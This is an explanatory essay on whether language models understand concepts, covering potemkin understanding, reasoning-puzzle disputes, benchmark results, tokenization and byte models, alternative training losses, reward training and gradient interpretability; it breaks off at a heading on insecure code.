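| Interpretation | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem | Accepts a 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
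| Person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | no | yes | no |
| Person who thinks any three-line poem is a haiku | yes | yes | yes |
| A possible language model | yes | no | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone by itself, because only a person with the correct interpretation would reject it. The model also rejects it, but still gets the 4-4-4 poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the lack of real ones, and call each such error a potemkin.

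Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models can have. Keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, or even if F_l only lies within F_h. Exam scores are still meaningful under this argument, since a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should also get about 95% of the rest right. But we may not be able to infer that it can do the other things we expect of a person with that score.

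*The Reversal Curse* gave one reason to think that models go wrong in their own ways. A model can name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her famous son, a mistake hardly anyone would make. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that when 21 models listed the properties of abstract concepts, they mentioned people's internal states less often than people do. Their answers correlated poorly with people's but well with each other's, and larger models came no closer to people. But someone can have unusual associations with a concept and still apply it correctly, so these differences alone don't show that the models misunderstood anything.

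### Defining a concept and using it

Most people would accept a clear definition as good evidence that someone understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

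The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined. In the classification task, a model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. In the generation task, it had to write an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change a text so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one.

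In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". A word like "about" would have fit, but the model wrote "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no, so it could state both facts the task required but did not apply them when completing the poem.

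| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

These figures cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Of the three error rates, the researchers doubled only the one for classification, so that a model that guessed between yes and no would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the errors came from a mistaken but consistent idea of each concept. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did so only about 2% of the time.

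A model could be consistent and still fail to use a concept. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, but it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for the older DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers also built an automatic test that needs no human labels. When a model had answered an exam question correctly, they asked it to write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers. They also had it grade answers in which it had deliberately included a subtle mistake. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. In one case, Claude had correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong.

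Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound, because a disagreement means the model made a mistake somewhere, but the model can also make the same mistake twice and agree with itself. However, this test starts from a single multiple-choice question, and a correct answer to one question is weak evidence of understanding. A person could easily answer one question about cousins correctly and get confused by the next.

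### How unusual are these errors?

Mancoridis and colleagues selected examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't test any people, so we don't know how often people would fail the same tasks. Students often learn a definition without being able to apply it. Someone who knows what a Nash equilibrium is might also make a mistake when constructing a game that has one.

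The researchers partly anticipated this objection. They tried stricter keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to memorised definitions alone, but it doesn't show how people would do.

Some of the scoring is also open to question. For psychological biases, the right answers were majority votes by three psychologists on whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with them 41% of the time, but misclassified only 9% of examples from game theory. Disagreeing with psychologists about a Reddit post is much weaker evidence of misunderstanding than failing to rhyme.

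In the generation task, a model could also understand the concept but fail to meet one of the extra conditions. One of those conditions seems to have been impossible. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs, so both players have the same set of payoffs. But the prompt for symmetric games could require all the numbers in both players' payoffs to be different. This affects only one of the 32 concepts, so it can't explain the overall result.

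The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a published rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models. Newer studies suggest that similar gaps have narrowed in the best models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life. All of them did better at understanding a person's situation than at working out what that person could do about it. The second score was on average 24% lower than the first. The difference was only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, and 28% to 37% for the four weakest.

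Models can also misjudge definitions of terms that they can define well themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models knew the terms well and noticed when a definition used one in the wrong context. But they often missed that a definition was incomplete, and they rejected some correct definitions because of connections they had made up.

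### A failure to understand or a limit of the test?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. People who know the grammar of their language still garble sentences when they're tired. A model's errors could similarly come from the conditions of a test. Some have more specific causes, such as tokens that hide a word's letters or a right answer that is improbable as text.

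In 2025, researchers argued over this distinction after *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles. Each puzzle could be made larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

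The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight discs, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

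Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. Some of the largest river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could only fail. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model sometimes stopped partway and explained that the full list of moves would be too long. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for a firm result.

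In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. They also rejected programs as evidence of understanding, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is well known and probably in the training data. They cited the Chinese room to argue that one can use a tool without understanding the problem.

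Early mistakes don't prove a limit on reasoning, because occasional slips would produce them too. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, it would complete all 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Having the algorithm wouldn't help much, since the model would still have to write out every move. But slips can't easily explain the failures on a river puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. With the same accuracy per move, a model that knew the solution would complete it about 90% of the time. That puzzle requires finding a safe order of crossings, so the failures there are better evidence of a limit on reasoning.

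A more informative experiment changes the conditions to see which errors disappear. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, contains sets of questions that require the same knowledge but increasingly difficult applications of it. When the prompt included the necessary facts, seven of the eight models got at least 83% of the intermediate questions right, but accuracy on the hardest questions ranged from 63% to 94%. Explaining how to apply the facts raised accuracy on these by another 3 to 15 percentage points. Missing knowledge therefore accounted for many, but not all, of the errors.

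*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studies whether models can apply what they recognise about other people's minds. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use that information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. Extra help in the prompt and further training both reduced such gaps. When help in the prompt is enough to reduce the gap, the model must already have had some of the ability it seemed to lack.

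### Problems meant to resist recall

Right answers can be as misleading as wrong ones. Researchers designed pairs of sentences that were supposed to require common sense. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and the reader has to say what needs to be "removed" in one sentence and "repaired" in the other. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains that word statistics are enough to find the answer, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

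Newer benchmarks try to rule out such shortcuts. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them private. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, in the hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20.

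Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those withheld from it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the model had memorised solutions, which should have made it do better on the problems OpenAI could see.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's figures as reproduced by Vellum. This version has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main score counts only the private ones, according to systems-analysis.ru. A score of 97.6% is therefore 40 out of 41. Astra missed only one private problem, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, and OpenAI's access to the other problems can't explain the result.

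The benchmark checks final answers, and Epoch allows models to search the web for relevant papers. A lucky guess is unlikely on problems this hard, but a right answer doesn't prove that every step behind it was sound. It also doesn't show whether the model saw why the solution works, which is what Gupta and Pruthi require for understanding a proof.

ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test, made up of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Ordinary people can solve the games, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both models from earlier in 2026.

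Astra did far better in September, but its score depended on the harness, the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

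Both measurements are of the same model, so the difference comes from the conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. Sol's low score was also partly due to how much it could remember. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

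It isn't clear which harness is fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had already tried. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models, and thinks a system with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

Astra's notes record where objects are, how they interact and which actions to take in which order, in a compact notation that it made up as it played. With the standard harness, these notes were the only way for Astra to carry forward what it had learned in earlier turns, so there is more reason to trust them than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds, which didn't match its computation. With the other harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying everything until something worked.

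These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model trained on tokens can only repeat familiar text. Unless the private games leaked, Astra had to work out new rules from the effects of its own actions and use them to plan. Bender and Koller's octopus failed at this kind of task when it faced a situation its messages hadn't covered. Sutton's objection still partly applies, because Astra's weights didn't change while it played, but the model could clearly learn from consequences within a game.

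How far this ability extends is less clear. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The argument about keystones still applies. A person who learned these games so efficiently would probably cope well with other unfamiliar problems, but we can't assume the same of a model without testing it. We also can't tell from the scores whether Astra relies on a few general principles or on many narrower methods.

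Astra's game scores also don't show what next-token prediction can do alone. Astra is a reasoning model, and Shojaee and colleagues say such models learn to review their own work through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Pretraining might have supplied most of the concepts Astra used in the games, while rewards taught it to explore, keep track of what it found and correct its mistakes. Patel argues that rewards can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, which suggests that the two stages depend on each other. Testing the same model before and after its reward training would help separate their contributions, but the published scores are for the finished system.

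## Does using the token as the unit limit what is learned?

Some of a language model's strange errors have little to do with the subject of the question and may come from the use of tokens. A model reads tokens, so it doesn't see individual letters. Training scores it on one token at a time, so a good paraphrase can count as a mistake. It also writes one token at a time, so it may have to start an answer before it has worked out how the answer ends. These problems are separate, and developers can change how a model reads, how it is scored or how it writes without changing the other two.

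### What a tokenizer hides

If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three index numbers, and nothing in them indicates that "berry" contains two r's.

The model can still learn this. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. A model that has learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two can add 1 + 0 + 2 and get 3. Finding the position of the last r takes more knowledge, because the model needs the length of each earlier token and the order of the letters in the last one. Counting from 0, "str" and "aw" fill positions 0 to 4, and the last r is at position 3 within "berry", so its position in the whole word is 5 + 3 = 8.

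Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models to count letters and find their positions in strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but found its first position only 44% of the time and its last position 32%. GPT-4o did best, with 89%, 65% and 63%. The models made more position errors when the letter was inside a long token. Counting errors depended little on how the tokenizer had split the word, but increased with longer words and higher counts. The way tokens hide letters therefore helps to explain why models misplace them, but many of the counting errors may come from difficulty with counting itself. The comparison can't settle this, because the models received every word as tokens.

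*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when small models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families counted letters in a word, they scored close to the 33% they would get by guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, usually "1", whatever the word. A model can often avoid the problem by first writing the word out letter by letter, which makes each letter its own token, or by running a short program.

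Tokens can also obscure the value of a digit. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, 98765 becomes "987" and "65", while 9876 becomes "987" and "6". The same token stands for 98,700 in one number and 9,870 in the other, so the model has to account for the digits that follow before it can add. Grouping from the right gives "98" and "765" for the first number and "9" and "876" for the second, so the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units.

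A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" may still know a lot about strawberries. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, argue that tokens are often poor building blocks for meaning. Tokenizers choose pieces that store text efficiently, and these often don't match morphemes, the smallest parts of words that carry meaning. If a tokenizer split "unhappy" into "unh" and "appy", for example, it would be harder for the model to apply what it had learned about "un-" from other words. Zimmerman and colleagues still think that patterns among tokens are enough for reasonably human-like language. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives their argument some support. Adding information about letters to the token embeddings improved results on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling.

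### Models that read bytes

The most direct test is to remove the tokenizer. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte. There are 256 possible bytes, while the ordinary models they trained for comparison had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

CUTE tests how well a model manipulates words and their letters. The smallest byte model, with 200 million weights, scored 99.2% on it. The token model of the same size scored 69.9%, and one with 3 billion weights scored only 80.8%. Both kinds of model learned by predicting what comes next, so that training method doesn't prevent a transformer from learning to spell.

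But a text has about four times as many bytes as tokens, so a byte model needs much more computation to read it. The byte models had a lower loss per byte of text than token models with the same number of weights, but did worse than token models given the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues ran text through the token models' layers four times, most of the gap in loss closed, and the token models answered questions better than the standard byte models. Much of the byte models' general advantage therefore seems to come from the extra computation. A lower loss also may not mean better answers, since *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) cites research in which loss per byte was inconsistent with accuracy on tasks.

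The byte models also formed chunks. When Wang and colleagues gave one a string of words to copy, its middle layers concentrated their attention near the ends of the words, even when there were no spaces between them. They then averaged the activations within each chunk in 7 of the model's 28 layers, so that about four bytes shared one list of numbers, and the model performed nearly as well as before. The same averaging seriously harmed a token model's performance almost wherever they tried it.

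Extra embeddings for sequences of several bytes helped the byte models form chunks, as did reading bytes in averaged groups of four during the first 30% of training. Still, chunks seem useful enough that a model without a tokenizer makes its own. Other designs have chunking built in. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes the Byte Latent Transformer, which uses a small model to start new chunks where the next byte is hard to predict, and reports that it matched token models at 8 billion weights.

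### When a synonym counts as a mistake

Training rewards the exact text whether the input is tokens or bytes. Suppose that in the training text, a sticker can be "placed" on a car, and the model gives the words below the probabilities shown, with the remaining 0.45 spread over other words. As before, a negative gradient means training will raise the word's score.

| Next word | Probability | Gradient from the usual loss | Gradient if any synonym counts | Gradient if all synonyms should be equally likely |
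|---|---|---|---|---|
| placed | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| put | 0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| attached | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| eaten | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

With the usual loss, training lowers the score of "put" three times as much as the score of "eaten", because the model had given "put" three times the probability. It makes no difference that "put" would have been fine and "eaten" absurd.

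Other writers use "put" in similar sentences, and training on those examples raises its score again. Over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers choose each word. Training on tokens therefore doesn't teach a model that synonyms are wrong. But it gives no direct signal that synonyms mean the same thing, so the model has to learn this from the contexts they share.

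In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that signal. They took sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and news summaries, and looked up synonyms and broader terms for the nouns. In one method, they kept the usual loss and trained Llama 3 8B on extra copies of each sentence in which one of these words replaced the noun. In the other, they changed the loss to the average of the losses on all the equivalent words, which gives the gradients in the last column. They trained each model on only about 8,000 sentences.

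Iyer and colleagues report that their concept-trained models did better than ordinary ones on all seven benchmarks, including tests for spam, hate speech and logical fallacies. But when the best models of each kind are compared, the gains were mostly between zero and about two percentage points. This comparison also favours the concept models, because their best was chosen from 32 versions and the best ordinary model from only eight trained on the same data. The choice of training text made a much larger difference. On GLUE, one of the benchmarks, the same concept method scored from 56% to 83% depending on which sentences it had trained on.

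They also found lower perplexity, a measure of how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. But the best results came from a model trained with the ordinary loss on sentences with substituted nouns. The models trained with the changed loss did far worse, with a perplexity of 333 in one comparison on YouTube comments, against 85 for ordinary training. Judging by the table, this may be because the average pushes every synonym towards the same probability, even if writers strongly prefer one of them. The synonyms were also loose. "Pie" and "cookie" were substituted for "cake", and a model that treated these words as interchangeable would understand less about the foods they refer to.

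A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new co-author avoids the first problem. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, use the loss

−log (p(placed) + p(put) + p(attached))

which falls when any of these words becomes more probable and doesn't require them to be equally likely. Its gradients are in the table's fourth column. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion weights on about two million tokens each, and included verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. The models' representations then matched people's judgments of which sentences are similar better than those of ordinarily trained models. They also answered more science and factual questions correctly, but did no better on common sense. Random sets of words in place of the synonyms didn't produce the same gains, so the meaning of the words mattered.

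Zhang and colleagues got the synonyms from the models, either by comparing their representations of the words or by asking their chat versions to choose. The models must already have learned from ordinary training which words could replace each other. The new loss made them use that knowledge more.

Meta's Large Concept Model makes a larger change by predicting whole sentences. According to a summary of *Large Concept Models*, a system called SONAR, which covers 200 languages, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the model learns to predict the list for the next sentence. Versions with 1.6 and 7 billion weights did well at summarising text. Such a model is penalised only slightly for predicting a paraphrase if its numbers are close to those of the original. But a text could continue with countless sentences, so the model can't give each one a probability as it would for tokens.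 If it is trained only to minimise the squared distance to the right list, and two very different sentences are equally likely, its best prediction is halfway between their lists and may not match any sensible sentence. Meta also tried methods that generate one possible continuation instead of an average.

### The pull of probable answers

Training on human-written text could also bias a model towards familiar answers when a task has only one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". Decoding takes the same steps for either shift, whether or not the message makes sense.

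GPT-4 was tested on a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when the answer was an improbable string of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. The shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the web. For one sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

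Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. In one example, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

An answer's probability should matter most when the model is unsure of the decoding. Suppose the letters make the right message four times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong message is a phrase ten times more common in text. The combined odds are then 10 to 4 in favor of the wrong message. If the model could decode the letters reliably, they would make the right answer thousands of times more likely, which would outweigh its rarity. Combining evidence this way is sensible for reading bad handwriting, and people probably do it with ciphers too. But a person who knew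 the rule and had time to check each letter wouldn't decode a remark about planning as one about the apocalypse.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with rewards. The model did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, almost as often as from the first letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable, even on some tasks where it was nearly always right.

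The researchers couldn't see o1's reasoning, so they don't know whether the bias arose while it was working out the answer or while it was choosing between possible answers. These results also don't show how strong the effect is in the much more capable models released since then. Changing the tokenizer probably wouldn't remove the bias, since a model trained on bytes also learns which texts are common.

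### Learning from the right answer so far

Writing one token at a time doesn't limit what a model can express. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a perfect next-token predictor could produce any text as often as people write it. Critics such as LeCun point out that real predictors make mistakes, and that these accumulate. Even rare mistakes would add up over the 255 moves of the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, for example. But a model that usually predicts well can check its work and go back to fix mistakes.

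In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that the model may never learn to predict well in the first place, which they consider a more serious problem. Training always shows the model the correct text so far, and this can make most of an answer too easy to predict.

They demonstrate this with a puzzle. The model gets a list of connections between numbered points, in random order, which form several paths leading out from one starting point. It also gets a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path that leads there. For example:

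- 4 → 9 → 1 → 6
- 4 → 2 → 8 → 3
- 4 → 7 → 5 → 0

If the start is 4 and the goal is 3, the answer is 4, 2, 8, 3. The easiest method is to work backwards from the goal. Only 8 connects to 3, only 2 connects to 8, and only 4 connects to 2.

But during training, when the model has to predict 8, it can already see the correct 2. It only has to find the connection that starts from 2 and copy the other end. It can then predict 3 from 8 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only for the first choice, between 9, 2 and 7, which requires looking ahead to the goal. The model could have learned parts of the backward search from predicting 8 and 3, but it can now predict them without searching. It therefore has to learn the entire search from the first choice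 alone, which turns out to be too hard. When the model later solves a puzzle without help, it picks one of the three paths more or less at random and follows it perfectly, often to the wrong end.

A transformer and Mamba, which has a different design, both failed at such puzzles even though the test puzzles were the same kind as the training puzzles. Similarly, the models in Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds learned the general rule only when the researchers hid the intermediate states.

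Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct answer, so that the model had to predict all its tokens at once from the puzzle alone. This solved the problem in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method "did not work consistently" but treats its successes as further evidence that seeing the correct prefix causes the problem.

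The puzzle is an extreme case, because nothing before the first choice gives a partial clue and a near miss is no better than any other mistake. Ordinary text offers many smaller hints about what is coming. That may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku could learn to choose a rhyme before writing the line, even though it was also given the correct preceding text during pretraining. The result shows that next-token prediction does not teach planning in every case where planning would help, but it could still do so in some.

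### Predicting several tokens at once

A less drastic remedy is multi-token prediction. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and small extra layers predict the second, third and later tokens. Training adds up the losses from all these predictions. The extra layers don't receive the tokens in between, so they can't rely on the correct answer to supply the intermediate steps. Developers usually discard these layers after training, and the model still writes one token at a time. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this method improved pretraining, and reports gains from using it in fine-tuning too.

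Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tested whether multi-token prediction also gives a model a more consistent map of the world. They argue that it should make the model's representations of different histories more similar when those histories lead to the same future. Two routes to the same intersection would then have more similar representations, which the taxi models lacked.

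They also found that predicting further ahead can teach a model false links. In a small example, one path runs A → C → E and another B → D → E. A model trained to predict both the next point and the one after it strengthened the link from A to D, although D never followed A in the data. Because both C and D lead to E, learning to predict E from A also strengthened the false link to D. To prevent such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One trains the model's internal prediction for a later position to match its activations after reading the actual tokens up to that point. The other brings that prediction closer to the embedding of the correct token.

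They then trained models on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan, using the tests that Vafa and colleagues had designed.

| Training | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Valid routes after forcing 1% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.3% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Next eight tokens | 99.5% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Next eight tokens with the extra terms | 99.8% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 73% |

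Even the best version scores far below the 1 that a true map would get on compression and distinction. In the earlier experiment, training on random routes raised both scores much more, although that model predicted only the next token. At least for this city, the range of routes in the training data seems to matter more than how far ahead the model predicts.

### From tokens to whole answers

Rewards seem to avoid several of these problems, because they judge the answer as a whole. The training still has to turn each reward into changes in token probabilities, though. In a common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward R of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each token the model wrote, training then uses the loss

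−(R − average reward) · log p(token)

If one of four solutions is right, the average reward is 0.25, so every token in the right solution gets a weight of 0.75 and every token in the other three gets −0.25. Training makes tokens with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. For example, if a token in the right solution had a probability of 0.4, the gradient on its raw score is 0.75 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.45, compared with −0.6 if it had been the next token in a training text. A wasted step in the right solution gets the same positive weight as the decisive one, and a good step in a wrong solution gets a negative weight. If all four solutions fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

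Rewarding the model for right answers resolves the complaint about synonyms, since any wording that leads to the right answer counts. The model also learns from its own writing, so it has no correct prefix to rely on. But rewards alone wouldn't make the path puzzle easy. If the model answers immediately, the reward shows only whether it chose the right path, which is less information than a training text that names the right first step. The advantage comes from letting the model write before it answers. If it sometimes starts at the goal and writes the path backwards, those attempts will succeed more often, and training will make the model do this more often.

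Whether reward training adds an ability depends on what the model could already do. Suppose a model solved a type of problem once in 100 attempts before the training and 90 times in 100 afterwards. Given 500 attempts, the original model would have found at least one right solution more than 99% of the time, so the training made an existing ability reliable. Researchers can check for this by giving both versions many attempts at the same problems, but the answers must be hard to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing will find it at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time.

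The difference between sharpening an old ability and adding a new one is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the model gets each right only once in 100 attempts. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely for rewards to help much. If developers first train it on easier problems until it gets each step right half the time, it will solve the harder problem about once in four attempts. Patel may be right that rewards only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, but repeated strengthening can still enable it to find solutions that the original model would almost never have found.

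The available results fit this mixed picture but don't settle how much rewards add. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 was far better at rare versions of tasks but kept the old bias towards probable answers. We would expect this if rewards had improved its methods without replacing what it learned from text. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the rewards from other changes. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games in 2026 don't settle this either. DeepSeek-R1's poor results at editing texts suggest that rewards for answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code, don't necessarily help a model use other concepts.

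## Do developers know what each piece of training data teaches?

Developers choose the texts and rewards used in training, but they mostly find out what a model learned by testing it afterwards. Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire compares training to an expensive lottery ticket in the company's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the objective and train again, hoping their tests cover everything they care about. McGrath calls learning "all-or-nothing" because a model picks up everything a text teaches, whether the developers want it or not.

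His example is a text that solves a simple maths problem in the voice of a pirate. The loss doesn't separate the maths from the rest of the text, so training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. The training even strengthens features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

McGrath admits that this is a toy problem. A developer could write new solutions without the pirate speech, or use preference training to teach the model to prefer a plain version of each solution to a pirate one. But both fixes require someone to notice the unwanted lesson first. Goodfire was founded to develop and apply interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need them. The best evidence for McGrath's complaint comes from other researchers, who have found that models learn lessons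 that would be hard to guess from reading the training data.

### Taking a gradient apart

McGrath's essay shows how to divide the effect of one text into parts that a person can name. The method uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a direction d and, at each token, a value f that says how active it is. The researcher runs the text through the model and calculates the gradient g, here for the activations instead of the weights. The score of a feature is then

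average over all tokens of f × (d · g)

The product d · g measures how fast the loss would rise if the feature became slightly stronger at that token. If the product is negative, strengthening the feature would make the text more probable, so training tends to strengthen it.

Here is an example with made-up numbers for a text of two tokens.

| Feature | f at each token | d · g at each token | Score |
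|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 2 and 1 | −0.3 and −0.1 | −0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0 and 3 | −0.2 and −0.2 | −0.30 |
| Double-checking a sum | 0 and 0 | −0.4 and −0.4 | 0 |

The first two scores show that this text teaches pirate speech about as strongly as arithmetic. The third score is zero because the double-checking feature isn't active yet, even though double-checking would lower the loss faster than either of the others. The method can therefore miss a lesson that is new to the model. It also misses anything for which the autoencoder has no feature, and its descriptions are only as accurate as the names researchers have given the features.

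More fundamentally, the score describes only what would help on this text, so it doesn't show whether the model will talk like a pirate in every conversation or only with users who do so. That depends on how the changed weights affect the model's behavior on other texts. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

According to McGrath, deleting only the pirate part of the gradient fails because the data still reward pirate speech, so the model learns to represent it another way. He says that other algorithms can select among the lessons, but that Goodfire's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

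### What insecure code taught

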